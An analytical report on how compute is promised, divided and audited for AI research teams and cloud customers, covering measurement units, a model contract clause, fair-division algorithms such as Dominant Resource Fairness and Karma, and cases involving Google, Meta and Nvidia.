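Google broke no public promise when it cut the compute of one of Noam Shazeer's teams. The published account omits the size of the cut and how long Google had expected the original allocation to last. The team could see that it had lost compute, but it had no agreed amount to claim.

Google's formal process for allocating compute is a safeguard only if senior people have to follow its results, and Sergey Brin's interventions show that they don't always. Even Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

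Both companies' teams relied on personal influence instead. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough influence to win compute for it, and the team lost that influence when he left. Shazeer clearly had standing at Google, which had paid so much to get him back, but that did not protect his team either. A written allocation would at least have forced Google to acknowledge that it was changing the terms.

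### Choosing a unit

Every unit makes something easy to check and leaves some way to comply on paper.

| Unit | What is easy to check | How a provider can comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A visitor can count them | Supply old chips, or new ones without enough power or a fast network |
| Chip-hours | Logs show when each chip was available | Offer the hours in scattered pieces or at short notice |
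| Operations | The parties can compare work done on different chips | Calculate the total from rated speeds that real jobs do not reach |
| Megawatts | An electricity meter gives the total | Use inefficient chips, or count the power for cooling |
| Money | Invoices and accounts show the payment | Raise the price, or value donated compute at an inflated price |

Suppose a provider promises 10^24 operations on chips rated at 10^15 operations per second. At the rated speed, it needs to supply about 278,000 chip-hours. If real jobs sustain only 4 × 10^14 operations per second, those hours yield 4 × 10^23 operations, or 40% of what the user expected.

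An obligation defined in megawatts can be ambiguous in a similar way. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, 10 megawatts can power about 7,700 H100s, but only about 6,150 if the figure covers the whole building and cooling takes a fifth of it.

Money is an especially weak measure of the obligation when a company provides its own compute, because the company can also set the price. A cloud provider might donate $10 million of credit at a list price of $5 per chip-hour, which buys 2 million hours. If ordinary customers pay $2.50, the donation is worth half its face value.

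Large commercial deals measure compute in whichever unit suits the parties. A letter from Senator Warren to OpenAI lists commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. Adding these together requires assuming a price per gigawatt. Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX has published figures in both units, more than 300 megawatts and up to $45 billion. Using both is a sensible precaution, because a price rise reduces how much compute the dollars buy but leaves the megawatts unchanged.

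Chip-hours on a named type of chip are usually the best unit for a research team. The team can compare them with its job records and knows roughly what it can do with them. The agreement also needs a conversion rate for newer chips. If a new chip finishes an agreed test job in half the time an H100 takes, one hour on it can count as two H100 hours.

### Setting the baseline and the schedule

A fixed amount is easier to check than a percentage. A team owed 300,000 chip-hours only needs to count what it receives. A team owed 5% of the fleet also needs to know the size of the fleet, which companies often treat as a trade secret. The company can also reduce the reported total by leaving out rented chips, capacity that serves customers, or machines that a subsidiary owns.

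But a fixed amount shrinks in relation to a growing fleet, as OpenAI's does in the example above. One solution is to promise the larger of a fixed minimum and a smaller percentage of the total. With the same growth, a promise of 20 units or 5% of the fleet, whichever is larger, would provide 20 units in each of the first two years, about 31 in the third and 78 in the fourth. If the company hides the size of its fleet, the team can still enforce the minimum.

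An annual total leaves the company too much freedom over timing. Suppose it owes 1.2 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 137 chips running continuously. It could provide nothing until December and then offer about 1,600 chips for the whole month. That would meet the annual total, but a team that had planned for 137 chips could probably not use twelve times as many at short notice. Quarterly minimums prevent this if the company cannot defer much of one quarter's obligation to a later one.

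The schedule should also give a calendar date for the first delivery, because an obligation that begins "when the data centre opens" may never take effect. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Wall Street Journal that suppliers often announce capacity and then cancel it or build much less. Arcee, an AI startup, had commitments for capital and compute from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late. A fixed date makes the supplier responsible for a delay unless the agreement excuses it.

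### Specifying quality and exceptions

Two clusters can provide the same number of chip-hours but be very different to work with, so the agreement should name the chip generation and the smallest group of chips that must share a fast network. A promise of 1,000 chips is of little use for a large training run if they are split into ten groups of 100 in different cities. Reliability and security matter too. Hindustan Times reports that some startups are now so short of compute that they sign with providers that have weak infrastructure or lack proper security.

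Priority determines whose job runs first, and interruption rights determine whether the operator can stop a job that has already started. Suppose a team saves its work every two hours and the operator interrupts the job every four hours. On average, the team loses an hour of work per interruption and spends another half hour restarting. The operator logs four hours of compute, but the team gets only 2.5 hours of useful work. An agreement can allow interruptions for part of the capacity, but it should count interruptible hours at less than full value.

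These terms are simple to write down, but testing some of them requires measurement as well as checking the log.

The agreement needs exceptions because hardware fails and courts can order a provider to suspend a customer. Exceptions are easy to check if the agreement lists them, sets a limit and requires notice. "Reasonable efforts" and "subject to business needs" are not proper exceptions, since a company can nearly always find a business need for scarce chips. If the company intends to let an executive reassign compute, the list should include that power so that the team knows how much of its allocation is secure.

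A limit also prevents the provider from stretching a legitimate exception, for example by passing off a long diversion of chips as maintenance. If maintenance may take up no more than 5% of the hours each quarter, a team owed 300,000 hours can lose 15,000 before it has a claim. The exceptions should also specify whether the provider has to make up the missing hours. The allocation rule should separately set out how to divide the remaining chips during a genuine shortage.

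### Deciding who keeps the record

The controller usually keeps the only complete record because it runs the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. This arrangement is cheap and produces detailed logs, but it lets the controller decide how to classify each job. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that executives often refused researchers who worked on things other than language models, or gave them too few credits to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute. Both statements could be true, depending on which projects count as foundational.

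It is easier to check who controls the compute than what it is for. If an agreement counts only the hours that a named team can assign to its own jobs, the company cannot comply by relabelling other departments' work. This doesn't guarantee good research, but the two sides no longer need to agree every quarter on what "safety" means.

The record should include refused requests as well as delivered hours. At OpenAI, the refusals became public only because people spoke to a journalist at some risk to themselves. A log of each request, with the date, the amount, the answer and the reason for the answer, would have been better evidence for both sides, since OpenAI could also have used it to show that a refusal was justified. If the provider and the recipient both keep copies, neither can alter the log without the other being able to detect it.

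### Recent pledges

It is hard to find a public pledge of compute for safety research that comes with a published metric or an outside audit. Recent pledges of other kinds often state only one of their terms clearly.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to charitable causes in October 2025 without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The second pledge is much smaller, but it has a deadline, so outsiders will be able to tell when it is overdue.

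Anthropic plans to give 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and to add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. If the baseline is $1 trillion, the first addition would come when the company reaches $1.5 trillion, but if it is $2 trillion, the company would have to reach $3 trillion. The additions are also at the board's discretion, so even a published baseline would not make them an obligation.

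OpenAI's contribution to the British government's Alignment Project, which funds outside research into making AI systems behave as intended, is easier to check. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists it as £5.6 million of a fund worth more than £27 million. The project also offers researchers access to compute, but Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026) does not state the amount.

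*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreement to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI promised one of them, Apollo Research, the "compute needed" for independent testing, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That could be more generous than a fixed quota, but the published promise includes no figure that would settle a disagreement between OpenAI and Apollo about what a test needs.

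The scheme's publication terms are a better model. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions, and can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something Apollo learned from employees. A compute auditor needs the same freedom, because a company may have good reasons to hide the size of its fleet, and readers should know when it has done so.

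### A model clause

The clause below is for a company that promises compute to an outside research institute. If the compute were promised to a team inside the company instead, the board could appoint the auditor. The numbers are illustrative, and a separate part of the agreement covers penalties.

1. **Amount.** In every calendar quarter from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2030, the Company will provide the Institute with 300,000 H100 chip-hours or 5% of the Company's total chip-hours in the previous quarter, whichever is larger. The total includes all chips that the Company or its subsidiaries own or rent, whatever they use them for.
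2. **Conversion.** For both figures, an hour on another type of chip counts as the number of H100 hours needed to do the same work on the test job in the annex.
3. **Quality.** At least four-fifths of the hours will be on groups of 128 or more chips that share one site and one fast network. The Company will not interrupt the Institute's jobs on these chips. Hours on chips where it may interrupt jobs count as half.
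4. **What counts.** An hour counts only if the Institute could choose the job and had at least 14 days' notice that the chip would be available. If the Institute leaves an available chip idle, the hour still counts.
5. **Exceptions.** The Company may provide less because of maintenance announced 14 days ahead, an equipment or power failure, a security emergency or a legal order. Except for legal orders, these reasons may excuse no more than 5% of the hours owed in a quarter. The Company will make up all missing hours in the next quarter, unless a legal order still prevents it. Demand from customers or from the Company's other projects is not an exception.
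6. **Record.** The Company will log the hours it provides, every interruption, and every request for more compute with its answer and reasons. It will send the log to the Institute and to an independent auditor within ten days of the end of the quarter. The auditor may inspect the records behind the Company's total and will publish the hours owed, the hours provided and a description of anything the Company withheld.
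7. **Breach.** The Company is in breach if it provides fewer hours than it owes for a quarter, after permitted exceptions, or fails to make up missing hours on time. It is also in breach if it does not deliver the log on time. Extra hours in a later quarter do not cancel a breach.
8. **Changes.** The Company may reduce these obligations only with the Institute's written consent, and both will publish the change before it takes effect.

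## Choosing a rule for dividing capacity

The 300,000 chip-hours in the model clause protect the institute as long as the company has enough chips for everyone. When a data centre opens late or every user wants more at once, the controller has to give some parties less than they expected. An allocation rule sets each party's share based on the parties' claims and the available capacity. Without one, the controller decides case by case, and a party that receives less can't tell a real shortage from favouritism.

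Four questions help in comparing rules. Do chips sit idle while somebody still needs them? Does the rule spread a shortage in a way the parties can accept? Can a party get more by exaggerating its needs? And can an outsider check the result?

### One shortage, three divisions

Suppose companies A, B and C claim 700, 400 and 300 accelerators from a cluster that has 900. The claims add up to 1,400, so the cluster is 500 short.

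Proportional division gives each party the same fraction of its claim, here 900/1,400 or about 64%. Equal losses subtracts the same number of chips, about 167, from each claim. Equal awards gives each party the same number of chips unless it asked for less. An old networking report, *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer*, writes equal awards as a = min(d, t), where a is a party's award, d is its claim and t is a common ceiling. The ceiling is set so that the awards use up the capacity, which makes it 300 here. Engineers call this rule max-min fairness because it makes the smallest awards as large as the claims and the capacity allow.

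| Rule | A claims 700 | B claims 400 | C claims 300 | C's award if it claims 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 450 | 257 | 193 | 318 |
| Equal awards | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Equal losses | 533 | 233 | 133 | 333 |

Each rule can be defended as fair, and each party will probably think the fairest rule is the one that gives it the most. A does best under equal losses, while B and C do best under equal awards. If they vote after the shortage has begun, B and C will outvote A and cut its award to 43% of its claim. A may then leave the pool and take its own chips. The parties are more likely to agree on a rule before they know who will need the most.

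The last column shows what C gains by doubling its claim. Under the proportional rule it gets 318 accelerators, 18 more than it can use, while A falls to 371 and B to 212. The equal-losses rule rewards the exaggeration even more. A and B have the same incentive to exaggerate. If all three double their claims, the proportional rule gives the original division again, but the claims no longer show what anybody needs.

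Under equal awards, a party gains nothing by exaggerating its claim, because a party that wants more than the ceiling already gets the ceiling. It can gain by splitting its claim, however. If A claims through two subsidiaries that ask for 350 each, the cluster has four claimants, the ceiling falls to 225 and A gets 450. An agreement that uses equal awards therefore has to count a company and its subsidiaries as one party. Proportional division doesn't have this weakness, since two claims of 350 receive as much as one of 700.

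Commercial contracts can fix the proportional rule by dividing capacity according to what each party has contracted to pay for. Suppose C signs a take-or-pay contract for 600 accelerators at $2 an hour each, although it needs only 300. The 300 idle chips cost it $432,000 in an ordinary 30-day month. If one month a year has a shortage like this one, C pays about $4.75 million for idle chips over the other eleven months and gains 107 usable chips during the shortage, or about 77,000 chip-hours. It therefore pays roughly $62 for each extra chip-hour, on top of the ordinary price.

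### Six kinds of rule

Fixed quotas ignore what teams currently claim to need, so no team gains by exaggerating. They also waste chips, because a team's needs vary from week to week. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) examined usage records from Google clusters and from the database company Snowflake. For 40–70% of users, the standard deviation of demand for processors and memory was at least half the average. A quota set at such a user's average demand will often be too large and often too small.

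Proportional shares avoid this waste if the claims are honest. A compromise is to give each party a quota and lend out whatever it doesn't need. In their slides for *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe a weighted version of max-min fairness that does this. If A, B and C have weights of 450, 250 and 200 and all want more than their shares, each gets an amount equal to its weight. If C needs only 100 one week, A and B divide the other 800 in the ratio 450 to 250, getting about 514 and 286.

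Priority classes suit work that can't wait, such as the response to a security incident. The controller serves the top class in full before serving the next. If A has top priority and B comes next, A gets 700 accelerators, B gets 200 and C gets none. This gives users a reason to describe their work as urgent, unless the top class costs more or carries conditions. Nvidia attaches such conditions to its official cloud partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia that want the status must now join Nvidia's system for tracking chips, according to a Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

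An auction makes a large claim expensive. Suppose an hour on one chip is worth $6 to B, $4 to C and $3 to A. If they bid honestly, B gets 400 chips, C gets 300 and A gets the remaining 200. If everyone pays the highest losing bid, the price is $3. But if A asks for only 200 chips, the claims add up to exactly 900, no bid loses, and the price drops to the seller's minimum. Auctions also favour rich bidders. Inside a company, teams bid with the company's money, so an auction moves the dispute from chips to budgets.

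With tradable credits, every team starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on chips or sell to another team. The starting budgets determine each team's initial buying power, so the parties can agree on them in advance. Other schemes forbid trade so that no team can buy priority. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes one in which users earn points by giving way and lose them by taking the resource. If users can also choose how many points to bid, they can give way when their work isn't urgent and save the points for a deadline.

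Allocation by review is the only one of the six rules that considers what the compute is for. A panel can favour a small medical project over a larger commercial one and ask an applicant to justify its numbers. But reviewers are slow, they may know the applicants, and an outsider can check only whether they followed the procedure. Google and OpenAI both allocate research compute by a kind of review, and a team's access at both depended heavily on senior people.

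| Rule | Efficiency | Fairness in a shortage | Resistance to inflated claims | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | Low when needs vary | Follows the original bargain | High | High |
| Proportional shares | High if claims are honest | Same percentage cut for all | Low, unless claims cost money | High if all claims are visible |
| Priority classes | High if the labels are accurate | Lowest class may get nothing | Low, unless priority has a cost | Moderate, because somebody must check the labels |
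| Tradable credits | High if trading is easy | Depends on the starting budgets | High | High with a shared ledger |
| Auctions | High with many bidders | Favours the rich | High, but large bidders can hold down the price | Moderate, because bids are often secret |
| Review | Depends on the panel | Can protect small users | Moderate | Low |

Most agreements combine several of these rules. A commercial lease might use fixed quotas in ordinary months, proportional cuts to the contracted amounts in a shortage, and a small priority class for emergencies.

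### Algorithms for clusters with changing demand

The rules described so far divide the chips once. A scheduler on a shared cluster divides them thousands of times a day, so its rule must also specify how much a team's past use counts against that team.

#### Fair-share scheduling

A fair-share scheduler puts jobs from light recent users ahead of jobs from heavy ones. It keeps a running total of each team's usage and discounts older usage at a steady rate. With a half-life of one week, 1,000 chip-hours count as 500 after a week and 62.5 after four. Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers, has a classic formula that sets a team's priority at 2^(−U/S), where U is the team's share of recent usage and S is its promised share. A team that has used exactly its promised share scores 0.5. If three teams were each promised a third, a team with half of the recent usage scores 0.35 and one with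 a sixth scores 0.71.

The half-life determines how long a team gets credit for having waited. Suppose A and B use 450 accelerators each for two months while C uses none. C then submits a job that could fill the whole cluster. If the scheduler goes by this score alone, C gets all 900 accelerators at first. With a half-life of one week, which is Slurm's default, C's decayed usage catches up with the others' after about four days, and C has to share again. With a half-life of four weeks, C keeps the whole cluster for nearly two weeks.

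Fair-share scheduling uses a formula whose settings an administrator can adjust, and the formula alone doesn't guarantee any team a minimum. An agreement that promises "fair-share access" should therefore state the half-life and the promised shares, and require notice before the administrator changes either.

#### Dominant Resource Fairness

Jobs need processor cores, memory and network capacity as well as accelerators, in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a way to compare such jobs. A user's dominant resource is the one of which it takes the largest fraction, and that fraction is its dominant share. The algorithm equalises users' dominant shares as far as capacity allows.

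For example, A and B might share a cluster with 100 accelerators and 1,000 processor cores. Each of A's training jobs needs 4 accelerators and 10 cores, which is 4% of the accelerators and 1% of the cores. Each of B's data-preparation jobs needs 1 accelerator and 50 cores, or 1% and 5%. A's dominant resource is accelerators and B's is cores. If A runs x jobs and B runs y, equal dominant shares require 4x = 5y. The cores run out first, when 10x + 50y = 1,000, so A runs 20 jobs and B runs 16. A then has 80% of the accelerators and B has 80% of the cores. If they had split both resources in half, A could have run 12 whole jobs and B 10.

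B can't improve on this by lying. If it claims that each job needs 100 cores, its dominant share rises twice as fast and the algorithm stops at 8 jobs. B would still hold 800 cores but only 8 accelerators, so it could run only half as many real jobs as before.

Ghodsi and colleagues prove four properties:

- Every user does at least as well as with an equal split of the cluster.
- Nobody gains by misstating its needs.
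- Nobody would prefer another user's allocation to its own.
- Nobody could get more without somebody else getting less.

The proofs assume that each user needs its resources in fixed proportions and that jobs can be made as small as necessary. A large training run violates the second assumption, because half the required chips may be useless to it. The properties also apply only to a single division of capacity, so they don't protect a team that uses little now and needs a lot later.

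#### Credits for lending chips

C has that problem if each of the three companies owns 300 of the 900 accelerators. A and B each want 600 in each of three months. C wants none for two months and then 1,800 for a final training run, so all three want the same total. If the cluster applies equal awards separately each month, A and B each get 450, 450 and 300, while C gets 0, 0 and 300. C's total is a quarter of A's or B's. Vuppalapati and colleagues show that this gap can grow in proportion to the number of users, even when their average needs are the same.

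The Karma algorithm keeps a ledger of each user's credits. Each user is guaranteed a fraction α of its normal share, and the rest goes into a common pool. The user receives free credits for that contribution, plus one credit whenever another user borrows an unused chip from its guaranteed share. Borrowing a chip from the pool uses one credit per period. When the pool runs short, users with more credits go first.

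With α at 0.5, each company has a guaranteed 150 chips. A and B still get 450 each in the first two months, but C has built up far more credit by the third. It receives its guaranteed 150 and the whole pool of 450, while A and B fall back to 150 each. Over three months C gets 600 chip-months instead of 300, and A and B get 1,050 each. (A chip-month is one chip for one month.)

Vuppalapati and colleagues state three guarantees for Karma: no chip that somebody wants stays idle, users can't increase their total by overstating their needs, and each new division is as fair as possible given what each user has already received. Users can still gain a little by understating their needs, but only if they can predict everyone else's demand, and they could lose heavily if they predict wrong. The guarantees assume that there is a single resource, that users can take it up and hand it back each period,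 and that users may lie to help themselves but never just to hurt others. On real workloads, Karma matched the total output of periodic max-min fairness and reduced the gap in performance between users by a factor of up to 2.4.

In a later, less favourable analysis, *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) point out that Karma's theoretical guarantees cover only the case where α is zero, and that some users can then do worse than if they had kept their own chips. Suppose A and B own 300 chips each. For two months A uses its own 300 and B's sit idle because nobody wants them. For the next two months each wants all 600. With α at zero, Karma gives B all 600 in the third month, because B has used less so far, and gives each of them 300 in the fourth. A ends with 900 chip-months, although it never borrowed a chip from B and would have had 1,200 without the pool.

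Zahedi and Freeman simulated 50 users over 500 rounds, using demand from Google's records. About 36% of users did worse under Karma than with fixed shares, even with α at 0.5, although the worst-off lost only about 4% on average. A company that expects to do worse than with fixed shares has a reason to stay out of the pool, so a rule that leaves some users worse off also weakens the agreement.

An alternative rule, LendRecoup, starts every company with a balance of zero. A company gains a credit for each chip it lends and loses one for each chip it borrows. In a shortage, its entitlement is its own chips plus its balance. In the three-company example, C has a balance of 600 after two months, while A and B each have a balance of −300. In the third month, C is entitled to 300 + 600 = 900 chips and A and B to 300 − 300 = 0, so each company finishes with 900 chip-months. No user in the simulation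 did worse than with fixed shares. However, LendRecoup scored lower than Karma on some measures of equality. The simulation's records also date from 2011 and cover ordinary processors.

LendRecoup can't prevent all lying either. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats all users alike can always repay lenders first, keep every wanted chip busy and make honest reporting each user's best strategy. In their counterexample, scaled to companies with 300 chips each, one company hides its need for 300 chips in the first round. That makes it look like a lender, and the priority it gains raises its total over five rounds from 1,200 to 1,350. To profit from such a lie, a company must predict later demand, which is hard in a cluster with hundreds of users but easier in an agreement among three AI developers who follow each other's product launches.

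| Algorithm | Best policy is to be honest | Nobody does worse than with its own chips | Repays earlier lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness in each period | Yes | Yes | No |
| Karma, α between 0 and 1 | Only against overstating needs | No | Partly |
| LendRecoup | Only if users ignore later rounds | Yes | Yes |

All three assume that chips can be reassigned every period without any loss. In the example, LendRecoup leaves A and B with no chips for a month. An agreement that uses a credit scheme needs periods long enough for jobs to save their work, and perhaps a guaranteed minimum like Karma's for services that can't stop.

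### Public pools and unused time

Public pools mostly allocate by review, because they exist to support work that would lose an auction. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers submit proposals, and successful applicants receive computing time contributed by federal agencies and companies. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, adjusts the process to the size of the request. In 2025 it opened separate routes for small trials, medium projects and large projects on its AI systems, so that a startup with a modest request doesn't have to wait for a full scientific review.

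India relies more on price. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies supply the GPUs and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible users. If a chip-hour costs $2.50, the user pays at least $1.50. Unlike free access, this discourages users from asking for hours they don't need. But a charge keeps out the poorest users, whom the pool may have been set up to help.

Free pools therefore need a way to take back unused time. Suppose a project receives 120,000 chip-hours for a year and has used 20,000 after six months, when an even pace would have used 60,000. The operator could reclaim half of the 40,000-hour gap, which leaves the project 80,000 hours for the second half of the year. The project can still catch up, and another project gets 20,000 hours while there is still time to use them.

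If the threshold is strict, researchers will run pointless jobs just before the review date to protect their allocation. A pool can reduce this by treating time that a project returns early as a loan, as the credit schemes do, and giving the project some priority when it applies again. The operator should also make allowances for delays outside the project's control, since a team waiting for a dataset or for the cluster to come back online is not hoarding.

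### Google's limits on Meta

Commercial suppliers rarely publish how they divide capacity during a shortage. On 28 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because Meta wanted more computing capacity than Google could provide. Google told Meta around March that it couldn't meet the full request, and the shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal projects, according to a Reuters summary in The Star's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). The limits were still in place in late June.

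The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people, and Google and Meta declined to comment (The Star, *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports*, 2026). But Google had already acknowledged the shortage publicly. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "we are compute-constrained in the near term" and that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand (Nusca, *Google*, 2026). In June Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for more capacity.

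Nothing in these reports suggests that Google broke a contract. Meta had asked to buy more than Google had, and Google also limited several other customers, though less severely. The reports don't describe how Google decided how much to cut each customer. Meta is a rival in AI, so Google may have had a reason to cut it first, but a neutral rule could also have given Meta the largest cut. In the earlier example, A has the largest claim and loses the most under both rules. Under proportional division, A loses 250 chips, B loses 143 and C loses 107. Under equal awards, A loses 400, B loses 100 and C loses nothing. To tell neutral rationing from discrimination, Meta would need to know the rule, the total capacity on offer and the percentage by which Google cut each customer.

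Meta had relied on Gemini to automate work such as removing harmful posts and scams, because it performed better than Meta's own Llama models. Meta told staff to use AI more efficiently and has been moving work to its newer model, Muse Spark. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026), a June staff memo described a planned system to track employees' AI use in real time, set budgets and limit spending. Meta was economising partly because its AI bill was rising, so it would probably have planned these budgets even without Google's limits.

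### Nvidia's approval of its partners' customers

A chip supplier can influence allocation even when it doesn't own the data centre. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the AI Compute Partnership, a programme to help smaller cloud companies borrow money for chips. Nvidia promises to rent part of a new data centre's capacity if the owner can't find other customers. It also gets a share of the owner's revenue above an agreed level.

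In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some of these companies they could rent the chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia also preferred that they divide the capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than lease it to one large one. Some providers objected that they should choose their own customers. Nvidia then paused some of the deals, and some of its employees worried about antitrust scrutiny, according to the article, which Mint reprinted as *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies*.

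Nvidia replied that the programme "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Some of the programme's deals could still be on hold, and Nvidia did not mention approved customers in the statement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* nevertheless treats the statement as a denial of the pause.

Nvidia had a financial reason to care who the customers were. By late July it had committed $36 billion under these agreements, typically for six years. If one tenant rents a whole site and then fails, Nvidia may have to pay for all the guaranteed capacity at once, whereas ten smaller tenants are less likely to fail together. Nvidia also profits when rents are high. People familiar with the deals told the Journal that it would receive half of the revenue above a base hourly rate. With a base rate of $2 and a rent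 of $3, that would be 50 cents an hour. Spreading the chips among smaller companies also keeps any single buyer from becoming powerful enough to bargain down Nvidia's prices, although the reports don't say that this was its aim.

Coverage of a similar report in November shows that accounts of a rule can differ when the supplier doesn't write it down. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia's sales staff had told cloud companies in person to limit their business with Chinese customers, and the condition applied only to future agreements. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes the condition as a requirement to earn at least 51% of revenue from customers outside China, while Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* describes it as a requirement to sell at least 51% of services to non-Chinese clients. The Yeni Şafak article adds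 that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

A limit on the share of a provider's business that goes to Chinese customers could be measured in chip-hours or in revenue, and the results can differ. Suppose a provider sells 45% of its chip-hours to Chinese customers at $4 an hour and the rest to others at $2. It would meet a 50% limit on hours but exceed a 50% limit on revenue, because Chinese customers bring in 62% of its income. It may also be unclear who counts as a Chinese customer. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is outside China but arguably still a Chinese client. A provider that has only heard the rule from a salesperson can't be sure which version applies to it.

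### Limits on a controller that also competes

Publishing the rule is the easiest safeguard to put in place. The published rule should include the formula, the order of any priority classes, the permitted exceptions and the date any changes take effect. After each shortage, the controller should tell every customer the total capacity it had to divide and the average cut, and let an auditor see the individual figures. Customers can then check their own awards without learning each other's plans.

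A published formula achieves little if whoever controls the capacity takes its own share before applying it. Suppose the owner of the 900 accelerators also wants 500 for its own models. If it takes those first, the three customers share 400, and proportional division gives A 200, B 114 and C 86. If the owner is instead treated as a fourth claimant, each claimant receives about 47% of its claim, which gives the owner 237, A 332, B 189 and C 142. Including the owner in the division changes the customers' awards more than most choices of formula would.

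The agreement can also assign the job of dividing the compute to people who don't use it. A cloud company could give the job to a unit that doesn't report to its AI laboratory, and a pool of rivals could hire an outside administrator. Separation within one company has limits, because both units answer to the same chief executive. A more realistic rule might let executives reassign up to 10% of the chips each quarter, as long as they record who ordered the change and why. In a cluster of 900 chips, at least 810 would still follow the formula.

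Dependent parties should also have a say in choosing the formula. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, groups that wrote their own rules were the best at following them. Under a simple majority vote, however, B and C could always outvote A and choose equal awards. One solution is to require support from a majority of the parties and from parties that contributed a majority of the chips. If A contributes 450 of the 900 chips, B and C can't change the rule without A, and A can't change it alone. The representatives should vote only on the rule and leave individual awards to the administrator, because a request for 700 accelerators may reveal to rivals that a party is about to train a new model.

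The main objection is that owners should decide how capacity is divided because they bear the cost. An owner that has borrowed billions to build a data centre loses the money if demand collapses, and it will build less if its customers can later vote themselves a larger share. The sums are large even for Nvidia, which has put more than $170 billion at risk supporting smaller AI cloud companies, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

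This is a good reason to let owners decide how much to sell. If the owner in the example needs 500 accelerators, it can reserve them openly and offer only 400, and its customers can look for the rest elsewhere. The objection is much weaker once the owner has sold the capacity, because customers bear part of the cost too. Startups often have to pay upfront, and Anthropic owes Google its minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity. An owner that wants the right to reclaim chips for its own models can write that into the contract and charge less for the compute it might take back.

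## Measuring whether the promised compute is delivered

A dependent party may not notice that its cluster has become 3% slower, because the speed may vary by more than that from one day to the next. Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, so a 3% shortfall would be worth $37.5 million a month. The slowdown might show up in the controller's logs, but a controller that quietly slowed the cluster has no reason to share them. The dependent party therefore needs to take its own measurements, starting while the cluster still works as promised.

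### Recording a baseline

The best time to start measuring is during acceptance, the trial period before the customer confirms that the supplier has delivered the cluster. The parties should list the chips by serial number, measure the speed of the network between them, and time a reference workload. This is a fixed job, such as 500 training steps, run with the same model, data, software and settings every time. Since the job never changes, a change in how long it takes suggests that something in the cluster has changed.

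Supercomputer centres have checked the performance of their machines for years. XDMoD, a tool for managing such machines, regularly runs small benchmark jobs called application kernels, which track performance as users experience it, according to *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018). XDMoD calculates a normal range for each kernel and flags slowdowns automatically. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (2018) used the kernels to measure how security patches for two processor flaws affected performance. The software company Red Hat had estimated that such patches could slow a system by 1–20%.

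A patch like this slows a cluster for a legitimate reason, so the parties should record a new baseline after any major software change. They can run the reference workload on patched and unpatched machines side by side to measure how much of the slowdown the patch causes.

After acceptance, the customer should run the workload at random times. If it ran at noon every Monday, the operator could keep the best chips free for it. The customer should also use its ordinary account and job names, and a random selection of its chips. A daily 20-minute run on 128 chips uses about 3,900 chip-hours a quarter, or 1.3% of the 300,000 in the earlier model clause.

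The operator runs the scheduler, so it may still recognise the reference workload and favour it. The customer can check for this by also tracking the speed of its real work. If its training jobs slow by 8% while the reference workload runs at the same speed, either the training jobs have changed or the operator is favouring the reference runs.

### Logging what arrives

| Measure | What to record | How a quiet reduction might appear | A common innocent cause |
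|---|---|---|---|
| Available chips | Chips that accept a job, checked every few minutes | Fewer chips, or the same number for fewer hours | Broken hardware awaiting repair |
| Queue time | Wait between submitting a job and its start | Longer waits for jobs of the same size | A rush before other users' deadlines |
| Interruptions | Time, length, stated reason and work lost | More frequent stops or slower restarts | One faulty chip that keeps failing |
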